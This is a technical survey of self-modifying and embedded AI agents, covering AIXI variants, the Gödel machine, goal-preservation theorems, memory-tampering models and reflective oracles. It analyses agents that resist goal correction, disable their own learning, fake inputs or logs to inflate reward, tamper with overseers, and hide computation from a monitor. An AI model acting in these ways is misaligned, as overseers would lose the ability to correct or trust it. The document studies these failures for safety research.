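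A second game involves no inspection of code. Rob and Omega get 2 each if they cooperate. Rob can exploit Omega's cooperation to get 3 and leave Omega with 0, but working out how takes a long computation, which heats the machine. Omega can measure the heat, and if it defects, each of them gets 1 whatever Rob does. If Omega defects whenever Rob heats up, Rob should skip the computation and get 2. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs in every cycle and cannot pause, so Omega defects and AIXItl gets 1.

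One commenter suggested that Rob could run hot all the time, so that Omega could learn nothing from the heat. If Rob then exploited Omega in a fraction $x$ of the rounds, Omega would get $2(1-x)$ on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Omega would do better to cooperate as long as $x$ was below 1/2, and Rob would average $2 + x$, more than the 2 from honest cooperation. This works if Omega weighs its payoffs, but not if it has committed to defecting against any hot machine.

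### Whether the wiring is to blame

Several commenters accepted the result of the game but blamed Rob's design. AIXItl only outputs symbols, so any robot that runs it needs another component to turn those symbols into movements. If this component cannot move right, no program can make the robot move right. One commenter therefore held that the game tests what Rob's body can do, not what AIXItl would choose. On this view, if the engineers let the output change Rob's registers, Rob still runs AIXItl but has a different body.

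Soares answered that such a machine runs AIXItl only at the first step. After that it runs whatever AIXItl wrote, and the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply. The new program might not even have a model of its environment. Another commenter expected the machine to replace itself with something useless almost immediately, but thought any agent that started without detailed knowledge of its own machinery would do the same. The script wins because its author knew the rules of the game.

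A more constructive reply described a way to let AIXItl write programs without destroying itself:

1. Rob's computer sends its current state to AIXItl as an observation.
2. AIXItl outputs a new program for Rob.
3. The computer stores a backup of its state, including AIXItl, where the new program cannot reach it.
4. The computer runs the new program to its end and then restores the backup.

This works because the programs must be written in a language in which every program eventually halts, and because the computer adds to each one the instruction to restore the backup. AIXItl still goes through an ordinary cycle of percepts and actions, but one of the actions is a complete program for the robot. Any amount of time may pass in the outside world before the next percept.

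This machine could win the precommitment game. Omega checks only R0 to R7, so the backup can go in any other register. Omega also allows any instructions after the last waiting loop, so AIXItl could submit a program that passes the check, drops the \$1, fetches the \$100 and brings it home. The backup would then put AIXItl back in control. If AIXItl first tried a useless program, it would lose that round but could still play the next.

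The construction refutes the claim that no machine running AIXItl can rewrite its own code. But its proposer admitted that AIXItl would still not understand that it might die. The proposer also admitted that something in the environment could interfere with the backup. If Omega insisted on an empty register, that might rule out the place where the backup was stored. The proposer suggested letting AIXItl's programs choose where to put the backup, with a check that they always restore it. If Omega wanted Rob to erase AIXItl for good, Omega would accept no backup, and the game would become the Simpleton Gambit.

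Soares thought engineers could probably make some such variant useful, but he considered this a backward way to study self-modification and preferred simple models designed for the purpose. His disagreement with the commenters here is partly about research method. Both sides accept that standard AIXItl loses with the original wiring, and that somebody has to foresee the need for different wiring.

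Another objection was that humans would also fail, since nobody can reprogram their brain or will it to stop giving off heat. Someone replied that people can sit in a bath of ice water or take a sedative. Soares answered that an ideal agent should win these games whether or not humans can.

### What AIXI can represent about its own machine

A longer dispute was about whether AIXI could predict the results of rewriting its code if its output did reach that code. One commenter pointed out that AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds in which, after a certain moment, AIXI's actions have no effect and some other part of the world, the "successor", controls the robot. AIXI could treat rewriting its code as handing the robot over to a successor, and choose the successor that would earn the most reward.

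The reply was that no successor in the class can be an exact copy of AIXI, since AIXI is not computable. This hardly matters for a handover to a simple script, as in the precommitment game. Evidence is a harder problem. If the successor hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that AIXI always chooses the actions, it starts with about a millionth of the weight. Both predict the same percepts until the first rewrite, so earlier rounds would leave the ratio unchanged. AIXI would have to take the successor hypothesis seriously before seeing any evidence for it.

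AIXI's defender accepted that a careless first experiment could wreck the machine, and suggested giving AIXI some instinct for self-preservation or a guardian until it had learned enough. The backup would be such a guardian. AIXI would also repeatedly experience handing the robot to another program, though always with a safe return at the end.

A different commenter argued that AIXI could learn about its machine by looking in a mirror. Its best hypothesis might be a detailed simulation of the room, in which the camera, cables and processor all obey ordinary physics, and AIXI could then conclude that cutting the processor in half would end its influence. After a long exchange with Soares and others, the commenter realized that this fails because each hypothesis takes AIXI's choice as an input. In the simulation, light travels from the mirror to the camera and a signal travels on to the processor,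 but AIXI's choice, rather than the simulated processor, sets the voltage on the output wire. AIXI's next choice would therefore still appear on the wire even if a laser had cut the simulated processor in two.

A hypothesis can include the successor idea, that the robot ignores the wire after the cut, but only as a separate rule, because the physics of the processor does not imply it. As Soares described the result, AIXI may notice that the machine's memory changes in step with its reasoning, but it would see no value in stopping a cosmic ray from corrupting that memory.

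The commenter had earlier assumed that a simulation could generate AIXI's actions as well as its percepts, and another participant briefly seemed to read the definition the same way. An agent defined that way would differ from AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter later studied a variant of this kind, which treats the whole sequence of actions and percepts as drawn from the universal distribution, and tried to prove which of the commonly alleged failures occur.

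Soares thought AIXI's problem was its prior, which excludes some ways the world could be, rather than its learning method, which he regarded as ordinary Bayesian updating. Ring and Orseau's formula avoids part of this problem, because an agent that submits its own next program and calculates what that program will do could offer Omega the right registers. But the formula doesn't help with the thermometer game, because the agent's computation takes place on an external device that gives off no heat in the world.

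## Would a rational agent change its own goals?

An agent that can rewrite its code might rewrite the part that contains its goal, replacing a hard goal with an easy one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that a chess robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it judges every plan by the chess that will result, and it would then play less chess.

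That essay also describes exceptions. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for adding the promotion of a marketer's products to its goals. Suppose the chess robot has enough electricity for 10 more games. A sponsor offers it power for 1,000 games if it will also value advertising, which would take up a quarter of its time. The robot accepts because it would then play 750 games instead of 10, which is better by its present goal. An agent of this kind protects its goal only because doing so usually serves that goal.

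### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) turned this reasoning into a design. His machine runs two programs side by side, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the designers' knowledge of the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a proof that switching to a new program now would bring more utility than continuing with the present code. When it finds one, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

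The machine takes the first rewrite that passes this test. This is less short-sighted than it looks, because the value of continuing with the present code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. If waiting a day were worth more than switching now, consistent axioms would not allow a proof that switching is better.

The machine can also change its utility function, but only after proving that the new function is better according to the old one. This rule still allows the machine to make itself less intelligent. In a world where the best plan is to repeat one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher, much as a reward-seeker would accept a genuine Simpleton Gambit.

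Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine could use AIXItl as its first program for acting in the world. AIXItl begins with an enormous search through proofs, during which it receives no reward. If pressing a lever always gave the maximum reward, a Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should interrupt this search and press the lever. AIXItl cannot do this because its search procedure is fixed. However, the Gödel machine has to ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof.

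### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard proved a related result for agents that compare expected utilities instead of searching for proofs. His model-based utility functions remove an agent's reason to fake its observations, and he asked whether the agent might then switch to a utility function that restores that reason. In his framework, a policy returns an action and the policy to use next. The agent chooses the pair with the highest expected utility according to its current utility function.

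His Proposition 4 states that such an agent will keep its policy, under three conditions:

- The agent discounts the future at a constant rate.
- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict gain.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to another policy were strictly better than staying. Then, after some observation, the other policy would have to choose an action and successor worth more than the original policy's pair. This is impossible because the original policy chooses the best pair after every history.

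Because the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, it stays the same when there is a tie. Schmidhuber's standard machine has the same condition, though he also describes a variant that accepts any change it can prove will not make things worse. Ties are harmless if the agent calculates correctly, but if it misjudges what a change will do, a disastrous change can look like a tie, and then only the preference for staying the same protects the agent.

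### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2016 paper, dropped the condition about strict gain and asked what an agent's calculation must include for self-modification to be safe. In their model, every action has two parts, an ordinary action $\check a_t$ and a modification. There are two kinds of modification:

- In policy modification, the agent chooses the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will act at the next step. A program that rewrites its code does this, and so does a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock.
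- In utility modification, the agent chooses its next utility function $u_{t+1}$, and from then on picks the actions that this function favours.

Ordinary learning counts as neither, because a learning algorithm is a single policy whose actions depend on the history. The model lets the agent make any modification at any step. It also assumes that percepts and utilities depend only on the ordinary actions, so the modification itself has no direct effect on the world.

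Let $h_k$ be the ordinary actions and percepts up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at every step. A hedonistic agent maximizes the expected value of the first sum below, while ignorant and realistic agents use the second:

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k) \qquad\qquad \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k).$$

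The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents score all steps with their present utility function. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose every later action, even if it modifies itself, while the realistic agent predicts what the modified policy will do.

### A goal that every outcome satisfies

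Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1, whatever happens, by typing a command. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, so the highest possible total is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and proper play scores 0.5 per step, for a total of 50. The agent can send the command along with its next move. Afterwards all moves are equally good by its new utility function, and suppose it types illegal moves, which score 0 by the original function.

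| Agent | Value it gives to keeping its goal | Value it gives to the swap | What it does | Total by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | Swaps | 0.5 |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | Either | 50 or 0.5 |
| Realistic | 50 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal | 50 |

By Theorem 14, swapping to the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent. The constant function gives a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy can achieve. The agent swaps even if it correctly predicts its illegal moves, because it scores them with the new function.

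By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to how it modifies itself. If two policies differ only in the modification they make at one step, the agent expects the same later actions from both, and neither the percepts nor the utility function depends on the modification. The sums that give the two policies' values are therefore equal term by term.

According to Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy in the chain also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policies have acted optimally so far, and the agent is considering a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy. The agent could take the same ordinary action and install the original policy instead, so an optimal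 agent does not choose the bad successor. It may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, as long as the new code chooses equally good actions. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce.

These theorems show that intelligence alone does not lead an agent to replace its goal with a trivial one, as some feared it would. The change appeals only to an agent that judges future outcomes by the utility function it will have then.

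Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges them by its present utility function. The "only if" is weaker than it sounds, because an ignorant agent also has optimal policies that never modify anything. They point out that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents too. Such an agent sees every modification as a tie, never a strict gain, so under Hibbard's rule it doesn't modify itself.

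That protection depends on the modification being a separate choice with no side effects, which is not true of the rover's rock. Suppose a shortcut over rocky ground raises the rover's total from 50 to 51, but has a probability $p$ of destroying its computer at once and reducing the total to 0. A realistic rover takes the shortcut only if $51(1-p) > 50$, which means $p$ is below about 2%. An ignorant rover expects 51 whatever $p$ is, a strict gain over 50, so it takes the shortcut even if destruction is almost certain.

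### Where AIXI falls

Everitt and colleagues describe agents with a dualistic view of the world as typically ignorant. AIXI fits this description because it plans as if its present rule will make every later choice, so it has no direct reason to replace or protect its goal. In the anvil argument, AIXI makes the same kind of mistake about an anvil that the ignorant rover makes about a rock.

However, Theorem 15 assumes that the agent expects the same percepts after any modification. AIXI can instead consider a world in which typing the command hands the game to a successor that plays illegal moves. If AIXI gives such a world enough weight, it will avoid the command as it would any other trap, but it may have little evidence for such a world before the first modification.

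AIXI would still want to use a delusion box to fix its reward at 1, and making the agent realistic would not prevent this. Everitt and colleagues note that even their realistic chess player might alter the chess program so that it rewards lost games, because Theorem 16 covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to its inputs.

### Goals that resist correction

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the designers specified it incorrectly, so it will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent that is supposed to learn its utility function over time may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it uses its current function to judge what it would learn later. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore at random if exploring lowers its expected utility.

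An ignorant agent has no such motive. The agent in the example with diamonds and rocks, for instance, ignored changes to its reward function and accepted correction. This indifference lets an agent damage itself, but it also makes the agent easier to correct.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from this line of work, that an agent has an incentive to modify the human process that enforces its goal if that process stands in its way. The 2016 theorems alone do not establish this, because their model includes nobody who could change the agent's utility function back. The conclusion requires a model that includes such a person, as the diamonds example does.

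The assumption that the world never reacts to a modification also rules out the chess robot's sponsor. If a realistic agent could meet such a sponsor, it would change its goal, and this would be the right decision by its original goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which tries to construct goals that accept updates, defines an incentive for goal tampering that covers this case. The definition caps the value of having a changed goal at the value of having kept the old one, then recalculates the agent's best action. If the best action changes, the goal gives an incentive for tampering. For the chess robot, the cap reduces the value of accepting the sponsor's offer from 750 games to 10, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer it.

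The paper also defines a goal as recursively corrigible if an agent with that goal accepts updates to it and creates only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Without the second requirement, an agent could accept every correction to itself while a helper it had built pursued the old goal.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but let the agent fall short of the best expected total by up to $\varepsilon$. They proved that the average loss at step $t$, measured over everything still to come, can reach

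$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The formula follows from discounting. At the start, the agent multiplies a loss at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$. A small permitted loss today can therefore hide a very large one in the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, or 1% of the highest possible total, the bound grows as follows:

| Step | Largest average loss from that step on, out of 100 |
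|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 7.4 |
| 300 | 20 |
| 400 | 55 |
| 460 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues constructed a chain of policies, each installing the next, that comes close to this bound. The first 459 policies score 1 at every step and the rest score 0. Measured from the start, the drop to 0 lowers the total by only 0.99, so the first policy is within its margin of error. A policy that cannot modify itself and stays within 1 of the best total at every step would never lose more than 1 from any point on.

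Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the error is again 1% of the maximum, the agent can lose everything from step 45 onwards. The bound also applies only to averages. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ could choose a successor that fails completely after a percept that has a 1% chance of occurring. The expected loss is 0.99, but in one case in a hundred the agent loses everything from the second step onwards.

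Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero recovers Theorem 16, which Tětek and colleagues say holds only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Both papers assume that every percept has a positive probability, so this qualification makes no difference after any finite number of steps.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge does not perform worse over time. Tětek and colleagues showed this for errors in its utility function, its beliefs about the environment, and its discount factor. By Theorem 16, the agent installs only successors that act optimally according to that same slightly wrong knowledge, so they are no worse than it is.

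The losses can still be large from the beginning. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that misjudges the utility of each step by 0.01 loses at most 2 out of 100. But if its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01, the bound on its loss is 99.5, which Tětek and colleagues prove is at most twice the true worst case. Small prediction errors can accumulate over a long future whether or not the agent can modify itself.

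The exponential decline is a worst case. An agent could choose a successor that eventually fails, but the result gives no reason why it would. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent and that it can modify itself without limit. Someone who discounts later steps because they truly care less about them, and not just for convenience, would have no complaint about the chain of policies, since by their standard it loses at most $\varepsilon$. Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing about its own errors would necessarily make an agent in their model more reluctant to modify itself, because its reasoning about those errors would be subject to the same errors.

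Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on work from 2025 that found a conflict between improving performance and staying able to learn. An agent might, for example, adopt a more flexible family of models because it fits past data better, but such a family generally needs more data before its predictions carry over to new cases. If the agent can increase this flexibility without limit, no fixed number of corrections is sure to suffice. According to the paper, general guarantees of learning hold only if a single limit on flexibility applies to every model the agent can reach. A realistic agent that correctly predicted the harm would count it against the change, but an agent that judged changes by their immediate results would not, even if it never changed its utility function.

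## Orseau and Ring's agents with no protected memory or processor

In the 2011 models, the environment could overwrite the agent's program, but the agent kept an accurate record of its past, and a device outside the world ran its code at infinite speed. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed both protections in 2012. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* describes a model in which the environment can rewrite the agent's record. In the model in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the environment also runs the agent's code.

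### Memories that may be false

In the memory model, the environment returns a complete history at every step, and the agent takes this history as its memory. If the environment leaves the memory intact, it returns the previous history with one new action and observation added. It might instead shorten the history, change parts of it, or replace it with one that never happened. The environment can't change the agent's code in this model, and the agent plans as AIXI does from whatever history it receives.

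A suspicious agent could check its recorded actions by working out what its policy would have done at each step. If the record shows something else, the record is false. Hardened AIXI recalculates its actions in the same way, but it trusts the percepts in its record. If the environment changes a percept and the recorded actions still fit the agent's policy, the agent can't detect the change with this check.

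The simplest trick is to make the agent forget. Suppose the environment lets the history grow for ten steps, deletes the last five, changes the most recent observation that remains, and repeats the process. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers about 500, and the environment has altered the record about 100 times. Every action still in the record is one the agent would have taken. The environment could also question the agent and then erase the questions.

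An agent with an accurate clock would notice the missing steps, so the environment has to construct a past of the right length, which requires predicting what the agent would have done in it. The prediction-seeking agent is easy to predict. If its observations are all zeros or all ones, it soon predicts them perfectly, and its actions settle into a routine that a program can copy. The environment can then alternate between a past of zeros and a past of ones forever. It can also do this to a reward-seeking agent that has stopped exploring.

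Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can deceive the knowledge-seeking agent in this way only a finite number of times. If a program could always predict the agent's actions, a second environment could differ from the true one only in its response to actions the agent never takes. The agent would never distinguish the two, which would contradict Orseau's earlier proof that it learns its environment. The argument falls short of a full proof because the environment might be able to turn a true history into a false but consistent one by some simple transformation, without predicting anything.

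Encrypting the memory would help only in worlds where the agent can write to its own memory. Orseau also told Muehlhauser that hiding a memory's contents can only delay an attacker, and that a robot could lose its memory in a collision, much as people do.

### Why a perfect agent may need a coin

AIXI doesn't need to act randomly, because its history never repeats and a fixed rule can therefore give a different action at every step. But an agent whose memory the environment keeps resetting may return to the same state again and again, and a fixed rule then gives the same action each time.

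Orseau and Ring prove that a robot with a fixed rule can do worse than one that acts at random. In a version of their example with two levers, a robot's entire memory each morning is a note left by the environment. On the second day the note is "0", and the robot pulls a lever. From then on, that lever gives no reward and leaves the note "0", while the other lever gives a reward of 1 and leaves the note "1". A robot with a fixed rule reads "0" on the third day, pulls the same lever as before and finds "0" again the next morning, so it never gets a reward. A robot that chooses a lever by tossing a fair coin every day gets an average reward of 0.5 per day.

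Their theorem compares fixed rules only with a uniformly random one. A robot can do much better by using the note and acting randomly only when it reads "0":

| Rule | Long-run average reward per day |
|---|---|
| Any fixed rule | 0 |
| A fair coin every day | 0.50 |
| After "0", left with probability 90%; after "1", always right | 0.95 |
| After "0", left with probability 99%; after "1", always right | 0.995 |

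The robot in the third row probably pulls left on the second day, which makes the right lever the one that gives the reward. It takes about ten days to try the right lever, and the note "1" then keeps it pulling right. As the probability of pulling left after "0" rises towards 100%, the average rises towards 1, but at exactly 100% the average falls to 0. The robot therefore needs some randomness, though very little. A pseudorandom number generator would not provide it, because it would have to store its state in the memory that the environment resets.

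### Guessing the time from one memory

An agent that knows its memory is unreliable doesn't know how many steps have passed or what it did before. It has only its present memory $m$, and it has to work out which environments could have produced this memory. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose the probability

$$P(m) = \sum_q w_q \,\frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t .$$

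Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, and $q_t$ is the memory it produces at step $t$. The inner sum adds up the discount factors $\gamma_t$ of all the steps at which $q$ produces $m$, and $\Gamma$ is the total of all the discount factors. The agent doesn't need to know the time to calculate this.

Suppose one environment always produces the same memory, while another divides its discounted time equally among 100 memories, including that one. If the two environments have equal prior weights, an agent with this memory should consider the first 100 times as probable as the second.

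The calculation becomes circular when the agent also acts. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do next, when it will have only its next memory. It will then have to consider every past that could have led to that memory, including the action it is choosing now. Orseau and Ring avoid the circle by averaging over all the action sequences the agent could have taken, as if it had acted at random. They concede that there may be no "perfect, canonical way" to assign these probabilities.

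### From AIXI's value to a fully embedded agent

The space-time model removes the agent's protections in several steps:

1. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward in all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI has the highest score, but on a real machine it would compute forever without taking its first action.
2. Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality is to fix a machine and score programs by what they achieve on it. Orseau and Ring combine this with Legg's measure. A program has limited memory and a limited number of computing steps per cycle, and if it takes too long, the machine uses a default action. It also outputs the program that will run next.
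3. The agent's code and memory move into the environment. As in the 2011 model, the environment decides which program runs next, and an external device runs it. Actions and observations no longer need a channel of their own, because the environment can read and write them in the agent's memory.
4. The environment runs the code too. The time limit disappears from the formula, because the agent gets whatever computation its world provides.

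The result is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

$\pi_1$ is the string of bits that the designers place in the world at the start, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of strings of at most $\tilde l$ bits. $\pi_t$ is the state that the environment has turned those bits into by step $t$, which may be longer than $\tilde l$ bits. $\Pi$ is the set of all such states, $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of states before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence through step $t$. $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ gives the sequence so far a score from 0 to 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. $V$ is the sum of the expected weighted scores, and $\pi^*$ is the best string to start with.

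Orseau and Ring's formula has a single maximum, over the agent's initial bits, whereas AIXI's has one for every future action. The rest of the formula averages over what the world may do afterwards, including what it may do to the agent. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the initial program make a genuine choice, and that they are themselves part of the environment.

### Which bits to start with

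Orseau described the problem to Muehlhauser as choosing the initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, on some computer or robot, that leads to the best expected future. A block of 10,000 bits has finitely many settings, so a best one exists even if nobody can compute which it is.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The designers can set the cells in one square, which would be 100 by 100 for 10,000 bits. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy it. The best way to set the square is the one expected to keep the heart intact longest, which may require detecting and avoiding gliders. The utility function doesn't have to appear anywhere in the square.

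The agent may also drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings, so Orseau and Ring suggest viewing $\pi_t$ at later steps as a window onto the part of the world that the utility function scores. The window can cover the whole world, so the utility could, for example, count every live cell on the grid.

### The three puzzles inside the model

Suppose the designers of a warehouse robot want it to deliver as many parcels as possible in 100 steps. They think there is a 50% chance that an anvil will fall on the robot's usual route after step 10 and destroy its computer. They compare five programs.

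| Initial program | Expected parcels |
|---|---|
| Delivers a parcel every step and never looks up | 55 |
| Looks up and dodges the anvil, delivering four parcels every five steps | 80 |
| Does the same, but erases its own code after step 50 | 40 |
| Spends 1,000 steps looking for a perfect plan before it moves | 0 |
| Writes false deliveries in its log and moves no parcels | 0 |

The second program is the best of the five. It doesn't need to understand that it runs on a computer, since looking up could be a simple reflex. The formula accounts for the damage from both the anvil and the erased code because $\rho$ includes the robot's computer. Slow planning is also a disadvantage, which AIXI's formula ignores. The model also covers Soares's thermometer game, because $\rho$ can include the heat from a long computation.

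The model lets the designers represent the danger correctly, but their choice is only as good as their $\rho$. If they thought the anvil had only a 5% chance of falling, the careless program would have an expected total of 95.5, and they would install it. Looking up is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 22%.

Whether the delusion box problem arises depends on what $u$ measures. If $u$ counts parcels in the warehouse, false log entries do not increase it. If it counts entries in the log, the best program would probably move the robot to safety and write false entries there, much like the reward-seeker that became a survival agent. Embedding the agent therefore does not remove the incentive to fake its inputs. The designers still have to describe parcels, not just records of them, in terms of the world's state.

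### An agent that has to choose its successor

According to Orseau and Ring, their framework avoids the problem of self-reference because it computes the value of each initial program from outside and selects the best one, which then deals with self-reference only as far as is useful. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) points out that a self-improving agent faces the same choice as its designers whenever it picks its next version, but has to make it by reasoning from inside the world about programs as powerful as itself.

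Their agent has a safe default action and takes another action only if it has a proof that the other action is at least as good. Suppose it wants to install a successor that works the same way. It can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it must assume in general that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both use the same proof system, this assumption lets the system prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, and an inconsistent system can prove that any action is good. Without the assumption, the agent may be unable to approve even an obviously safe rewrite.

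Fallenstein and Soares give an example of an agent that trusts its later versions too much. The agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting seems fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

One partial solution is a series of proof systems in which an agent using one system trusts only the next weaker one. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify seven rewrites and then has to stop. Another series allows unlimited rewrites, but only for claims of a restricted form, such as the claim that the agent will not have destroyed the world by any given time.

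### Whether the model assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the space-time model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions can be a useful theory of intelligence. Wyeth had written in 2024 that no theory of embedded agency was fully satisfying, and that Orseau and Ring's might come closest. These judgments are compatible, because a formula can state a problem correctly without giving much help in solving it.

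AIXI's definition leads to theorems about how fast it learns. The space-time paper proves nothing comparable about $\pi^*$, because almost everything depends on $\rho$ and $u$, which it leaves unspecified. For example, if the utility were 1 for as long as a certain block of matter kept its shape, a stone might be the optimal agent. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, which represents the universe we live in.

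Orseau already knew the complaint that the framework is too general. He told Muehlhauser that it does allow stones, but that the real world is like this too. An artificial agent might copy itself or spread over many computers and robots, leaving no clear boundary around it. He wanted a definition closer to reality rather than one that made theorems easy to prove. This is a good defence of the formula as a description, but it doesn't answer Wyeth and Hutter's doubt about its usefulness.

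Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, replaces the formula's unspecified $\rho$ with the universal prior, updated on the agent's present state of mind. The resulting hypotheses still describe all kinds of physical objects as well as minds, and Leuenberger does not specify the utility function.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that earlier work on universal agents, including Orseau and Ring's, did not consider how an agent with limited capacity should learn. They also assume that each part of the world is directly affected only by its neighbours. In the Game of Life, for example, the next state of a 10-by-10 block depends only on the block and the 44 cells around it. They prove that if the outside world affects an agent's internal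 state only through its inputs, the agent and the rest of the world interact like an ordinary agent and an environment it can only partly observe. In this case, the usual boundary between agent and environment follows from the world's physics, although the agent is still computed as part of the world.

Lewandowski and colleagues also give the agent a specific goal, which they call interactivity: behaving in ways that are increasingly complex but still predictable from its past experience. The agent's capacity limits how well it can do this, and an agent that stops learning falls short of the best possible score. These results reveal more about learning than Orseau and Ring's formula does, but they don't apply to agents with other goals, such as delivering parcels.

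## Versions of AIXI that model their own actions

Orseau and Ring's space-time model drops most of AIXI's components, so AIXI's theorems about learning no longer apply. Other researchers have kept AIXI's universal prior and planning but changed what the agent can predict. Reflective AIXI can predict machines as powerful as itself. Self-AIXI, joint AIXI and the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions, whereas hardened AIXI only recalculates its actions afterwards.

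### The grain of truth problem

A real agent cannot be more powerful than the world that runs it, but AIXI is more powerful than every environment it considers. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor pointed out in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015) that AIXI therefore cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI.

Adding AIXI to its own hypothesis class does not help, because the best agent for the enlarged class generally lies outside that class too. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. The goal is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to uncertainty about that class. Small classes of this kind are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect forever after. The best response to any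 mixture of these strategies is also in the class. However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that the class loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

### How a reflective oracle works

Reflective AIXI solves the problem with a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle with a randomized program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. The oracle returns 1 if the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ is higher than $p$, and 0 if it is lower. $T$ may use the same oracle, so the oracle has to give correct answers about programs that depend on its answers.

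The oracle can avoid contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability equals $p$ exactly. Suppose $T$ asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, $T$ always outputs 0, and if it always answers 0, $T$ always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

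The oracle also handles programs that never produce an output, by dividing their missing probability among the possible outputs. The probabilities in every environment in reflective AIXI's class therefore add up to 1, so reflective AIXI cannot represent death as missing probability. It has to represent death as something like a blank screen with a reward of 0.

To choose between two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

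$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big],$$

where $V$ is the best value it can expect after each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal. The agent never has to find out whether two values are exactly equal, which is one of the things that make ordinary AIXI so hard to compute.

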